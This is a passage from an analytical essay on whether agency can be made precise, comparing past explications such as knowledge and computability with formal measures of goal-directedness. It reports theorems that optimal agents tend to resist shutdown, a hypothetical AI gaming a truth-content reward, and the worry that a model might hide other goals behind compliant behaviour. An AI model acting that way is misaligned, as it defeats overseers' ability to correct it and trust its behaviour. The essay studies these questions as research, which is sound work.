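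Most philosophers concluded that the search had failed, but some specialists disagree. Surovell, in *Empirical Significance, Predictive Power, and Explication*, points out that Carnap's 1956 criterion already avoids Church's trick by testing single terms before whole sentences. A term passes if some sentence containing it makes a difference to the prediction of an observable event. Richard Creath and Gerhard Schurz later repaired other faults, and Surovell says that nobody has refuted their repairs. But he objects that every existing criterion wrongly excludes terms that make a theory's predictions easier to calculate without adding new predictions. He suggests giving up the general criterion and explicating the notion case by case. Lutz (2017), in *Carnap on empirical significance*, argues that one of Carnap's three approaches succeeded.

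Leitgeb (2023), in *Vindicating the verifiability criterion*, uses probability instead of implication. He calls a sentence meaningful if some possible evidence would raise or lower its probability, relative to a chosen language and a chosen set of reasonable degrees of belief. He accepts that the verdict may change with these choices. This seems a good explicatum of some concept, but it can no longer do what Ayer wanted, because a critic who wanted to dismiss "The Absolute is lazy" would first have to show that no reasonable person's beliefs connect it with anything observable.

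The positivists may also have started from the wrong explicandum. Leitgeb quotes Sober's example "undetectable angels exist". Nobody can test this sentence, but it is not gibberish, since people understand it.

### Knowledge

Most of the modern debate about knowledge started from the definition that a person knows something if it is true, she believes it, and her belief is justified. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* says that critics in the twentieth century were the first to state this definition. Textbooks often present it as the view of many centuries, which the entry calls a convenient fiction.

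The most important critic was Edmund Gettier, in a 1963 paper. In one of his cases, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. Smith has strong evidence that Jones will get it, and he has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. He infers that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. But Smith gets the job, and he happens to have ten coins in his own pocket. His belief was true and justified, but it was not knowledge.

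One repair requires that the belief not rest on a false step, such as Smith's assumption that Jones would get the job. But suppose a man drives through a district full of fake barns, which are only painted fronts, and happens to look at the one real barn. He infers nothing false, yet many philosophers deny that he knows it is a barn. Other repairs depend on what would have happened in other circumstances. Under the *sensitivity* condition, a person knows something only if they would not have believed it had it been false. Under the *safety* condition, they know it only if they could not easily have been wrong. Both conditions imply that the man does not know he is looking at a barn. But a person who believes a theorem because a coin landed heads meets both conditions in their simple forms, since a theorem could not have been false.

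No analysis of knowledge has won wide acceptance, and some philosophers now doubt that knowledge can be analyzed. This is partly because, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, participants in the debate tend to agree that an analysis should classify every case correctly in every possible world, so one imaginary counterexample is enough to refute it. Carnap asked only for agreement in most cases, and justified true belief plausibly achieves that. By his criteria, its main faults are that "justified" is about as vague as "knows" and that nobody has found many general truths by using the definition.

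### What a list of successes proves

Suppose attempts to make a vague concept precise succeed either 10 or 60 per cent of the time, and someone considers the two rates equally likely. She then reads about five attempts, all successful. Her conclusion about the rate should depend on how the author chose them.

| How the author chose the five cases | Chance of five successes if the rate is 10% | Chance if the rate is 60% | Probability that the rate is 60%, after reading |
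|---|---|---|---|
| At random from all attempts | 0.00001 | 0.078 | 99.99% |
| Each failure a fiftieth as likely to appear as each success | 0.44 | 0.94 | 68% |
| Only from the successes | 1 | 1 | 50% |

If the author chose at random, five successes are 7,776 times as likely at the higher rate, and the reader can be nearly certain that the rate is 60 per cent. If the author chose only successes, the list contains five successes at either rate, provided there have been enough attempts. The reader then learns only that the rate is not zero, and is as uncertain as before about which rate is correct. A list of fifty successes would not help her.

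This bias does not undermine Wentworth's argument, which requires only one success. Soares's claim that humanity has a good track record may be true, but the cases he lists do not support it unless he would also have mentioned a comparable failure. Critics of deconfusion do not seem to have published this objection, although it is familiar elsewhere. For example, One Useful Thing's *When Survivorship Bias meets Superstitious Learning* applies it to business, where most press stories are about the habits of successful founders.

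Carnap, Popper, Ayer and Gettier are included here because their projects ran into trouble, so adding them to the list of successes does not correct its bias. Counting successes and failures in the combined list would only measure how hard someone had looked for each.

### A list drawn up in advance

A fairer sample would consist of attempts listed before anyone knew how they would end. Hilbert's sixth problem, his 1900 call for axioms for physics, beginning with probability and mechanics, is a small sample of this kind.

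Kolmogorov gave probability its axioms thirty-three years after Hilbert's request, though people still disagree about what probabilities mean. Mechanics changed while mathematicians were working on it, as relativity and quantum mechanics replaced Newton's theory at high speeds and small scales. Von Neumann gave quantum mechanics a rigorous mathematical form in 1932, but the quantum field theories that physicists use for elementary particles have long lacked a complete rigorous foundation. So the request led to a clear success in probability, considerable partial success in mechanics, and a task that was still open a century later.

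Two or three cases are too few to establish a success rate. Hilbert also picked subjects that already had a lot of working mathematics, so his sample probably overstates the odds of success for a concept that has less.

Carnap's examples of questions that philosophers ask too early were about causality and life. Pearl later made part of causality exact, while biologists explained life without needing an exact definition of it. A future historian could use Wentworth's list of notions that still need a True Name as a sample, because he wrote it before he could know which of them would get one.

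### Two replies

A defender of the precedents can say that a stalled project may still succeed. Robinson gave infinitesimals a rigorous basis more than two centuries after Berkeley attacked them, so anyone who had counted them as a failure in 1900 would have been wrong. Stalled projects can also lead to useful work. Putnam's proof against Carnap led to formal learning theory, which studies what a learner can reliably discover in the long run, and Solomonoff's work on the shortest program also grew out of Carnap's project.

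This is a fair point against dividing attempts into successes and failures, but it helps the argument from precedent less than it seems to. Alignment researchers want a concept of agency they can rely on, and neither an unexpected benefit to another field nor a project that restarts after two hundred years would meet that need.

The defender can also say that philosophers ask for too much. The standard used to reject definitions of knowledge would also rule out Shannon's measure, which assigns no information to the digits of π. Engineers accept a concept that is good enough for the job. French (2015), in *Philosophy as Conceptual Engineering*, argues that Carnap took the same approach, looking for a satisfactory inductive logic among many possible ones without supposing that only one was correct. Carnap wrote that better explicata than c* might be found in future, so by his own account its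 defects were a reason to keep looking.

The reply works for many purposes, and it makes the history of inductive logic look much better. It is weakest for Wentworth's purpose. A philosopher who invents a district of fake barns is looking for a case where the definition doesn't match the intention, and Wentworth expects a powerful optimizer to find such cases too. If someone rewarded an AI system for the truth content of its theories, the system could raise its score by adding claims about green cheese to any false theory it held. A definition of agency that engineers would accept for ordinary use might therefore still fail as a True Name, and looking for strange counterexamples, as philosophers do, would be a good way to find out.

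## Formal concepts of agency and what they have yielded

Economists have had an exact concept of a rational agent since the 1940s, and computer scientists have proposed several more since 2007. All these concepts are exact enough to prove theorems about, but it is harder to tell whether they have been fruitful.

### Expected utility

In the 1940s John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved a theorem about a person who chooses between lotteries, meaning prospects with known probabilities. They assumed four things about her preferences:

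1. Given any two lotteries, she prefers one or is indifferent between them.
2. If she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C.
3. If she prefers A to B and B to C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good to her as B.
4. If she prefers A to B, she still prefers A when someone mixes the same chance of C into both.

One can then give every outcome a number, its utility, so that she always prefers the lottery with the higher average utility. Suppose she likes tea best, then coffee, then water. Let tea have a utility of 1 and water 0. If getting coffee for sure is as good to her as a 70 per cent chance of tea and a 30 per cent chance of water, coffee has a utility of 0.7. The numbers are unique apart from the choice of zero and unit, as with temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit.

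Expected utility maximization is the oldest explicatum of rational agency, and economists have built game theory and the theory of insurance on it. People's choices don't always fit it. In 1953 Maurice Allais described two choices. The first is between a certain million dollars and a lottery with a 10 per cent chance of five million, an 89 per cent chance of one million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. The second is between an 11 per cent chance of one million and a 10 per cent chance of five million. Many people take the certain million in the first and the chance of five million in the second. If the utility of getting nothing is set at 0, the certain million is better only if 0.11 times the utility of one million exceeds 0.10 times the utility of five million, and preferring the chance of five million in the second choice requires the reverse.

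In 2018 the alignment researcher Rohin Shah pointed out a worse fault in using the theory to recognize agents. If utility may depend on everything that happens, any behaviour maximizes some utility function. A rock on a hillside, for example, maximizes the function that assigns 1 to the rock staying where it is and 0 to everything else. Von Neumann and Morgenstern did not face this problem because they started with a person who has preferences. Their theorem constrains the goals of something we already take to be an agent, but it cannot tell us whether something is an agent.

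### Universal intelligence

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) proposed a single score for any system that receives observations and rewards and returns actions. The system could be a program or a person pressing buttons. They chose rewards for the reason that psychologists train animals with food, since nobody can explain to a rat, or to an arbitrary machine, what its goal is. The score is

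Υ(π) = Σ_μ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment, a computable rule for producing observations and rewards. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment, which is at most 1. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that describes it. An environment with a 10-bit description therefore counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 20-bit description.

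The weights favour agents that expect simple patterns. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, most people say 10, although a more complicated formula that fits the same numbers gives 58. Legg and Hutter accepted that an agent that expects simple patterns sometimes does worse than a less intelligent one. In their example, a man lays out twenty ten-dollar notes and asks "Yes or No?" about each in turn. Anyone who says yes gets the note, until the thirteenth, when the man shoots anyone who says yes. An intelligent player would have learned to keep saying yes, while a player who hadn't noticed the pattern might survive.

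Legg and Veness (2011) acknowledge in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that it is difficult to build a practical test from an uncomputable score. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the attempt to relate intelligence to performance in decisions but rejects the preference for simple hypotheses that the weights are based on.

The most damaging result came from Hutter himself. The choice of universal machine changes a string's Kolmogorov complexity by at most a constant, but Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that universal intelligence has no comparable guarantee. Suppose an agent's first action determines whether it receives a reward of 1 forever or 0 forever. Someone can choose a universal machine that gives this environment a weight of 0.999. Every agent that starts with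 the rewarded action then scores above 0.999, and every agent that starts with the other scores below 0.001.

They showed that for any computable way of behaving, even doing nothing, some universal machine gives it almost the highest possible score. Hutter's own ideal agent, AIXI, maximizes the score when it and the measure use the same machine, but the measure can rank it near the bottom when they use different ones. Suppose AIXI's machine gives great weight to an environment that pays zero reward forever after any departure from some foolish routine. AIXI will then follow the routine as long as it brings more than a negligible reward, and because it never departs from the routine, it never learns that doing so would be harmless. Such a machine needs only a short program to imitate an ordinary one, about ten bits long if "negligible" means less than one thousandth of the maximum reward.

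Leike and Hutter call these machines unnatural, but nobody has defined which machines are natural. Their theorem still shows one advantage of exact definitions, since nobody could have proved it about the informal idea of doing well in many environments.

### Acting differently if the effects were different

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) propose what they call the first formal causal definition of agents. Roughly, an agent is a system that would adapt its behaviour if its actions influenced the world in a different way. A mouse that runs left to reach some cheese would learn to go right if the maze were rebuilt so that the left passage led away from the cheese, whereas a ball that rolls left would keep rolling left. Safety analyses had often assumed which parts of a system were agents, and Kenton and colleagues derived an algorithm for finding them from data.

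Unlike expected utility, this definition excludes the rock. It also excludes the thermostat, according to Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues at IBM Research in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025). A thermostat would keep switching the heater on in a cold room even if someone had rewired the heater to cool. They adapt the definition into a scale that runs from thermostats through self-driving cars and language models to humans. But they place systems on the scale by informal judgement, without the discovery algorithm, so their work is better evidence that the idea is helpful than that its exact form is.

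### How well a goal predicts behaviour

The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that we are justified in ascribing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict what it does. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) quantify this idea in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*. Their measure, *maximum-entropy goal-directedness*, is how much better one can predict a system's behaviour by assuming that it pursues a stated goal, with some degree of competence, than by assuming that it acts at random.

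Suppose a mouse in the middle of a corridor sees cheese on the left or right and moves towards it 80 per cent of the time.

1. Give reaching the cheese a utility of 1 and missing it a utility of −1.
2. For each average utility the mouse could achieve, take the behaviour that achieves it and is otherwise as random as possible. This gives a family of predictions in which the chance of moving towards the cheese is e^β/(e^β + e^(−β)). The number β stands for competence. At β = 0 the mouse moves at random, and as β grows it almost always finds the cheese.
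3. Find the β that best predicts this mouse. It is ln 2, or about 0.69, which gives the right chance of 80 per cent.
4. Score the prediction by the average logarithm of the probability it gave to what the mouse did, which is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2, or −0.50. Predicting at random would score ln 0.5, or −0.69. The difference is 0.19.

On MacDermott and colleagues' measure of goal-directedness, a mouse that always reaches the cheese scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that runs away from the cheese 80 per cent of the time scores 0.19, the same as one that runs towards it 80 per cent of the time, because consistently avoiding something is as unlikely to be an accident as consistently seeking it. MacDermott and colleagues proved that doubling all the utilities leaves the score unchanged, and that a system scores 0 for any goal it cannot affect.

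They tested the measure on a 4-by-10 grid where wind sometimes blows the agent towards a cliff. They scored the best strategy for goal regions of one to four squares, once against the true goal and once against the best-fitting goal found with a small neural network.

| Squares in the goal region | Score for the true goal | Score for the best-fitting goal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
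| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

A larger region is easier to reach, so reaching it is weaker evidence of trying. The best-fitting goal keeps its high score because the strategy always heads for the nearest goal squares, so its behaviour looks aimed only at those. With one square, a perfect search would have found a goal scoring at least as high as the true one, but the neural network guarantees only a lower bound on the best score. Scores also fall quickly as behaviour becomes less consistent. In a separate experiment, the true goal scored only 2.4 when the strategy acted randomly a tenth of the time, and 0.2 when it did so half the time.

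The measure still depends on which goals are allowed. If a goal may refer to the system's own actions, every system that behaves predictably, including a rock, gets the highest possible score. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by considering only goals about other variables, such as where the agent ends up. They conclude that there is little point in measuring a language model's goal-directedness with respect to the text it writes. The score also depends only on behaviour in situations that actually arise, so two almost identical strategies can get very different scores if one early difference leads them to different places.

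The causal definition and the predictive measure give different results for thermostats. One can predict a thermostat's behaviour almost perfectly by assuming that it wants the room at 20 degrees, so it should score near the maximum on MacDermott and colleagues' measure. MacDermott and colleagues criticize the causal definition because it requires a modeller to label some variables as "mechanisms". Kenton and colleagues' algorithm finds an agent in a causal model of the mouse that has these labels, but not in a model of the same situation without them. Nobody has proved the two concepts equivalent, and the thermostat case suggests that they are not.

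Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, start from another explicandum. They argue that autonomy and goal-directedness cannot serve every purpose people have for the concept of agency. They require that a system act on beliefs and desires, that its actions follow rationally from them, and that an observer can trace the actions back to them. Their metric is *empowerment*, the Shannon capacity of the channel from a system's actions to what it expects to observe. A lever whose two positions reliably produce different results gives its user 1 bit of empowerment, and a lever connected to nothing gives 0. They produced cases of zero, intermediate and high agency by changing the internal model of a simulated agent in a T-shaped maze. But empowerment measures how much a system can influence, whatever it wants, so a high value is not evidence that the system has a goal.

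### Is goal-directedness in the eye of the beholder?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Some of their objections concern cases in which nothing the system does matters. For example, if a mouse has no cheese to find, or if its every move leads into a black hole, wandering is as good a strategy as any. They admit that such problems are easy to fix, and a score of 0 seems reasonable in both cases.

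Their objection about how finely to describe a goal is more serious. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want this cheese, any cheese, or simply not to be hungry. A tennis player may want to win, or to win by a certain margin. The same behaviour often fits all these goals, and they see no general way to choose between them without precise definitions that would be impractical outside toy examples. In the grid with four goal squares, for example, the same strategy scores 18.9 for the region it was meant to reach and 35.4 for a narrower goal that nobody gave it.

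Another example involves two mice that can smell the cheese and watch each other. If one mouse walks away from the cheese, the other has to decide whether the first is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell, which depends on what it thinks the first mouse thinks. The known methods for handling such cases require too much computation as the number of possible decisions grows.

Measures of goal-directedness depend on a formal model that someone has to supply. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that such a measure indicates only how well the model fits a system, but this is too strong. Mutual information also depends on a supplied probability model, and engineers still rely on it. In practice, the measures need to pass Regnault's test, and nobody seems to have applied it to them systematically.

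### Theorems about agents

In 2008 Steve Omohundro argued informally that AI systems with almost any goal would seek resources and resist being switched off. Alexander Turner, Logan Smith and colleagues made part of this argument exact in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). For example, suppose a machine can turn left, which leads to one final state, or right, which lets it reach any of three others, and its goal concerns only the final state. If its preferences among the four states are random, the state it most prefers is on the right three times out of four, so turning right is usually best.

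Turner and colleagues extended this to any finite environment with a suitable symmetry. If one option offers a copy of everything another offers, and more, then for any goal, at least as many reshuffled versions of that goal favour the larger option as favour the smaller. Being switched off usually leaves very few options, so most goals, in this sense, favour avoiding it. The theorem assumes that the agent observes everything and acts optimally, though Turner and Prasad Tadepalli later weakened the optimality assumption. But training doesn't pick goals by reshuffling them, and Turner has warned against using the result to forecast what trained systems will do.

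Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt proved in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (2024) that any agent that performs well under a wide enough range of interventions in its environment must have learned an approximate causal model, in Pearl's sense, of that environment. They assumed that the agent's decision does not affect its reward through other variables in the environment. Richens, David Abel and colleagues dropped this assumption in *General Agents Contain World Models* (2025), and their proof gives a method for recovering the model from the agent's choices.

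Suppose that pulling a lever opens a door 70 per cent of the time, and a robot must choose between two tasks that each involve pulling the lever a hundred times. The robot succeeds at the first task if the door opens more than r times, and at the second if the door opens at most r times. A competent robot chooses the first task when r is well below 70 and the second when r is well above 70. An observer can therefore estimate the probability by varying r and noting where the robot switches, without looking inside the robot. The estimate improves as the robot becomes more competent and the tasks longer. Agents that pursue only immediate results need not contain a model of such probabilities.

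These theorems assume a finite, unchanging environment that the agent can fully observe and in which it can get from any state to any other. They are also less surprising once one sees that doing the tasks amounts to answering questions about probabilities. Still, they settle a dispute over the roboticist Rodney Brooks's argument, made around 1990, that a robot could use the world as its own model. They show that he was wrong about agents that can carry out long combinations of tasks. However, the theorems concern what an agent must know, and Wentworth mainly wants to detect what it is trying to do.

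MIRI's best-known result also concerns an agent's beliefs. *Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, considers a reasoner that gives probabilities to mathematical statements it has not yet proved or refuted. It treats each probability as the price of a ticket that pays a dollar if the statement is true, and requires that no trader using an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits without risking more than a fixed sum. This requirement resembles Ville's betting test for random sequences. The paper describes an algorithm that meets it and proves what the algorithm learns. For instance, the algorithm learns to give about 10 per cent to the claim that a very distant digit of π is a 7, long before it can calculate the digit, provided that no efficient strategy can predict the digits better. But the algorithm is far too slow to run in practice, and the guarantees hold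 only in the long run.

### Tests on language models

A system may fail at a task because it lacks the ability or because it isn't trying. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate the two. They define goal-directedness as

GD = (actual performance − random performance) / (performance with full use of its abilities − random performance)

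Suppose the task is to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, and random pairs average 15 cm. If a model could reach 17 cm by making full use of its ability to measure, but actually averages 16 cm, its score is 1/2. A model that measures badly can still score 1 if it makes full use of the ability it has.

The researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, using three, four or five simulated blocks between 5 and 10 cm high. Each measurement had a random error of about 10 per cent, but models could repeat measurements without limit. The researchers tested each model 30 times on every task and component skill at each number of blocks, then simulated how well it would do if it combined its skills fully. Other tasks required two towers of nearly equal height. In some of these, each action had a 20 per cent chance of being replaced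 by a random one, and each of the environment's replies had a 20 per cent chance of including an irrelevant Wikipedia passage.

Most of the models did not fully use their abilities. They often took too few measurements when measuring was only one step of a larger task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to a full score. Scores were fairly consistent across tasks, and motivational prompts helped only somewhat.

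This is the most practical of the measures, but it doesn't account for the ability to combine skills. A model that takes measurements well in isolation but badly as part of a plan may be unable to keep track of both the measuring and the plan, and the formula would count that as a lack of effort. The models tested are also several generations old, and Everitt and colleagues had to leave out reasoning models, which often invented the environment's replies.

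Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, studied one small model, GPT-OSS-20B, as it moved towards a goal square in mazes of different sizes. It chose the best move less often in larger and denser mazes, but rotating or reflecting a maze made no significant difference. When it needed a key to open a door, it succeeded in all 100 runs. When the researchers removed the door, making the key useless, the model still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its mistaken moves were towards the key. In mazes with two equally short routes, one with a useless key on it, the model collected the key in 67 per cent of runs.

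A measure that assumed only the stated goal would count those moves as noise, though they follow a pattern. Arghal and colleagues therefore also trained probes, small programs used to predict facts about a situation from a network's internal activity. The probes recovered a rough map of where the model and the goal were, and the model's moves mostly fitted that map. Researchers can then judge the moves against what the model apparently believed as well as against the true maze.

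They think behaviour alone cannot be enough to identify a system's goals, partly because a system with other goals could behave as its developers wish when that served its purposes. They also cite a proof by Bellot and colleagues that one can infer a goal from behaviour only to the extent that the system's model of the world matches the real one. In principle, someone who can design any environment can identify an agent's goal by experiment, if the agent acts optimally and generalizes perfectly.

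### The record after ten years

Turing introduced his definition of computability and used it to settle Hilbert's decision problem in the same paper. By 1946 Kleene and Post had founded a general theory of unsolvable problems, and Turing had designed an electronic computer. Within ten years of Shannon's paper, Richard Hamming had published his error-correcting codes and David Huffman had found how to construct the shortest possible code of the kind Shannon described. Pearl's do-calculus was not proved complete until eleven years after he introduced it, and health researchers were slow to adopt his causal graphs.

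Among the recent concepts of agency, only universal intelligence is old enough for the same comparison. Ten years after Legg and Hutter's paper, the main results were approximations and a proof that the scores depend on an arbitrary choice. The causal definition is four years old and maximum-entropy goal-directedness is two. They have produced sound theorems, small experiments and a few adaptations by other researchers, but nobody has yet used them to settle a question as important as the decision problem or the capacity of a noisy channel. The theorems on power-seeking and world models come closest, but their assumptions exclude most real systems.

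The formal measures also seem to have had little practical use. MacDermott and colleagues hoped that theirs would help people evaluate dangerous capabilities, and Everitt and colleagues suggested monitoring goal-directedness during training. But no AI laboratory seems to have used any of these measures in the safety evaluations or system cards (the reports that accompany new models) that it published in 2026. The laboratories know about the work, since Everitt, Kenton and Richens did much of it at Google DeepMind, so a more likely reason is that the measures are hard to apply. Everitt's measure requires a separate test of every skill a task involves, and MacDermott's requires running many alternative strategies in the same environment, which is rarely possible outside a simulation.

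Defenders reply that the field is young and has few researchers. The slow start of Kolmogorov's theory of conditional probability supports the first point. The shortage of researchers explains less, since only a handful of logicians worked on computability in 1936 and they had a decisive result within the year. But those logicians were answering an exact question posed by Hilbert, while researchers on agency do not yet agree on whether a thermostat is an agent.

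## What made the successes possible, and whether agency meets the conditions

An exact question like Hilbert's may explain why the logicians of 1936 succeeded. The argument from precedent depends on explanations of this kind, because its fourth premise is that agency resembles the past cases in whatever made them succeed. The histories of those cases suggest six conditions:

1. People agreed on the clear cases before anyone had a definition.
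2. Somebody had a sharp problem that nobody could solve without a definition.
3. The necessary mathematics already existed.
4. The people who made the concept precise were willing to drop part of it.
5. Independently proposed definitions turned out to agree.
6. There was a working practice to systematize, with results that people already trusted.

Here is how seven successes and six stalled attempts compare. Many of the entries are debatable.

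| Concept | Outcome | Clear cases | Sharp problem | Mathematics | Part dropped | Definitions agree | Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computability | precise | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Shannon's information | precise | partly | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Probability | precise | yes | partly | yes | yes | partly | yes |
| Random sequences | precise | partly | partly | yes | yes | partly | partly |
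| Limits | precise | yes | partly | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Effects of interventions | precise | yes | yes | yes | yes | partly | yes |
| Temperature | precise | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Semantic information | stalled | yes | no | yes | partly | no | no |
| Actual causation | stalled | yes | partly | yes | no | no | yes |
| Inductive logic | stalled | yes | no | yes | partly | no | yes |
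| Closeness to the truth | stalled | yes | no | yes | no | no | no |
| Meaningfulness | stalled | partly | no | yes | no | no | no |
| Knowledge | stalled | yes | no | partly | no | no | no |

### Which conditions survive

The successful and the stalled attempts both had agreement on clear cases. Philosophers gave up the definition of knowledge as justified true belief because nearly all of them agreed that Gettier's Smith did not know that the man who would get the job had ten coins in his pocket. Without that agreement, the case would not have worked as a counterexample.

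The available mathematics doesn't distinguish the successes from the failures either. Popper and Ayer had modern logic, and Bar-Hillel and Carnap used the same logarithms of probabilities as Shannon. A concept may be impossible to define precisely without the right mathematics, as randomness was for von Mises before anyone had defined computability. So lacking either clear cases or the right mathematics would count against an attempt to define agency, but having both is only weak evidence that it would succeed.

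Two pairs of cases are more useful because the attempts in each pair share a word, "information" or "cause", and most of their mathematics. Shannon wanted to know how fast a channel can carry messages, and he left out meaning. Bar-Hillel and Carnap kept meaning, but no engineering problem depended on their answer. Pearl asked what would happen if someone intervened in a system, and he left out who was responsible for what. When he and Halpern used the same models to define the cause of a particular event, they judged each version by whether it fitted invented examples. In both pairs, the successful attempt had a sharper problem and dropped more of the ordinary concept.

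A working practice is weaker evidence that a definition will succeed. Courts had long assigned causes and statisticians had long weighed evidence, but the definitions of cause and evidence failed anyway. A working practice still helped most of the successes. Agreement between definitions is also more common among the successes, although Shannon's information lacks it. It is better treated as a sign of success than as a cause, because definitions cannot agree until they have been written.

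These conditions come from cases whose outcomes are already known, which makes them less reliable than the table makes them look. Every precise concept differs from the vague one it replaces, so a historian can always say that a successful definition left something out. A problem may also look well defined only because somebody solved it. That is less of a worry for the decision problem and the disagreement between thermometers, since people stated both clearly before they had an answer.

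Expected utility, which is not in the table, also fits the conditions. Von Neumann and Morgenstern needed numerical payoffs because the players in their theory of games may choose at random, and one cannot average payoffs that are only ranked. They gave up trying to measure satisfaction itself, and gamblers and insurers had been averaging sums of money for centuries. The case is a weak test of the conditions, though, because it is another success and its outcome was already known.

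### Clear cases and a sharp problem

Agency does fairly well on clear cases. In the comments on *We are confused about agency*, a 2026 LessWrong post, one reader listed twenty candidates and another judged whether they were agents. The second reader gave a plain yes to eleven, including a nematode worm, an ant swarm, a dog, a robot arm, Amazon and the language model Claude, and a no to evolution by natural selection. The same reader considered a thermostat a very weak agent or not one at all, and found it only sometimes useful to think of the United Kingdom as an agent.

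But people disagree about AI systems, the cases that matter most for alignment. Another commenter on the post holds that an agent must maintain itself and set its own goals, and that people who see agency in anything that generates text are projecting their own qualities onto it. A third asks whether anyone can rule out that physics itself is an agent. In simple cases, a moving body takes the path that makes a quantity called action as small as possible, so one can describe it as optimizing. In *Agents without Agency*, Timaite and Castelle contest the starting assumption that agency is purely a property of an individual.

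Agency does much worse on the condition of having a sharp problem to solve. *Agent foundations* (Altair, 2025) argues for studying agents mathematically and cites Turing as someone who worked out the nature of computation so that people could build better computers. Two readers questioned this, and one recalled from Andrew Hodges's biography that Turing designed his theory to solve Hilbert's decision problem. Altair replied that he was not very confident of his version. The readers were right, and this matters for the analogy because Turing needed his definition to answer an exact question that someone else had already asked.

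The questions in *Why Agent Foundations?* have a different form. Wentworth's examples include what it means for part of the world to optimize and how an agent can model a world bigger than itself. These are mostly requests for a definition or a theory, so they can't independently test one.

*Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path* (Rice and Manheim, 2022) collects four arguments for MIRI's research on agents, and two of them come closer to a sharp problem. In one, the aim is a theory precise enough to build at least one advanced AI system that people understand and can predict. In the other, the aim is a theory that lets people predict roughly what *any* advanced AI system will do, including systems built by methods that nobody understands. Rice and Manheim found no MIRI researcher who argued for the second, more ambitious aim, but Wentworth argues for it.

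The halting problem gives a reason to prefer the modest aim. No program can determine whether an arbitrary program will stop, yet programmers can easily write programs that provably stop. *We are confused about agency* similarly argues in its comments that it is often easier to design something that works predictably than to check whether an arbitrary thing does. But a theory that covers only systems built to fit it would not help anyone find a goal in a network that has already been trained.

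### What a theory of agency could leave out

Shannon could leave meaning out of his definition of information because the person who receives a telegram interprets it, and the engineer only has to deliver the words. Other successful definitions also left something for their users to supply. A statistician decides what her probabilities measure, and a doctor who uses Pearl's method draws the causal graph.

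Under the same conditions, a definition of agency can leave out some of what people mean by the word. Researchers can find out whether an AI system will resist being switched off without knowing whether it is conscious, has free will or deserves blame.

The existing definitions also don't explain where a system's goals come from, and they usually rely on someone else to specify them. Von Neumann and Morgenstern start from a person's preferences, Legg and Hutter from rewards, and MacDermott and colleagues from a set of candidate goals. This causes few problems when an economist can ask the person what she prefers or a programmer has written the rewards. But nobody can specify a trained network's goals, and alignment researchers wanted a definition of agency to help find them, so these definitions leave out what those researchers need most.

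Shannon ignored meaning because a channel must work for every message, which suggests a way around this problem. People may want to be able to correct an AI system before they know which goal it has acquired, and that requires a design that works for every goal. Alignment researchers call a system *corrigible* if it lets people correct it. A theory of corrigibility might be useful even if it leaves out the content of goals.

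Turner and colleagues' theorem on power-seeking already has this general form, but its result is discouraging, because in the environments it covers, most goals favour avoiding being switched off. A corrigible design would therefore have to change how a system acts on its goal, so that the usual incentive no longer applies. *We are confused about agency* lists this among the problems that remain difficult and perhaps confusing, and asks what it would mean for one system to reliably let another correct it. Even a complete answer would let people stop a system with a bad goal but would not show them that the goal was bad.

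### Momentum or fitness

Some researchers, most famously Richard Ngo, doubt that there is an elegant theory of agency. According to the wiki page *Something like realism about rationality*, Ngo introduced the phrase "realism about rationality" in September 2018 for the opposing view that reasoning and intelligence are more like momentum than like evolutionary fitness.

Momentum is mass times velocity, whatever the object is made of. Biologists cannot give a similar formula for an organism's fitness in terms of simpler traits, because fitness depends on the whole organism and its environment. A thick coat, for example, helps in the Arctic but harms in the Sahara. Ngo thought reasoning was more like fitness than momentum, partly because human and animal intelligence and neural networks are all so messy.

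The contrast is real but shows less than it seems to, because biologists have an exact theory that uses fitness. If one variant of an asexual organism leaves 10 per cent more offspring per generation than another and starts as 1 per cent of the population, it will make up half after about 48 generations, whatever makes it fitter. The theory takes fitness as given, just as expected utility theory takes preferences as given. To find out which variant is fitter, a biologist has to study the organisms or count their offspring.

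If agency is like fitness, a precise and fruitful theory is still possible, but it might not contain what Wentworth is looking for. Researchers would have to work out each system's goals case by case.

In 2025, Ngo wrote in a comment on Altair's post that his position had changed "dramatically" and that he now endorsed something very close to rationality realism, though he would need to reread his essay to say how close. He added that people should treat sociology and ethics much more like physics. He gave no argument for the change in the comment, so it does not rebut what he wrote in 2018, but it would be inaccurate to cite him as a current sceptic.

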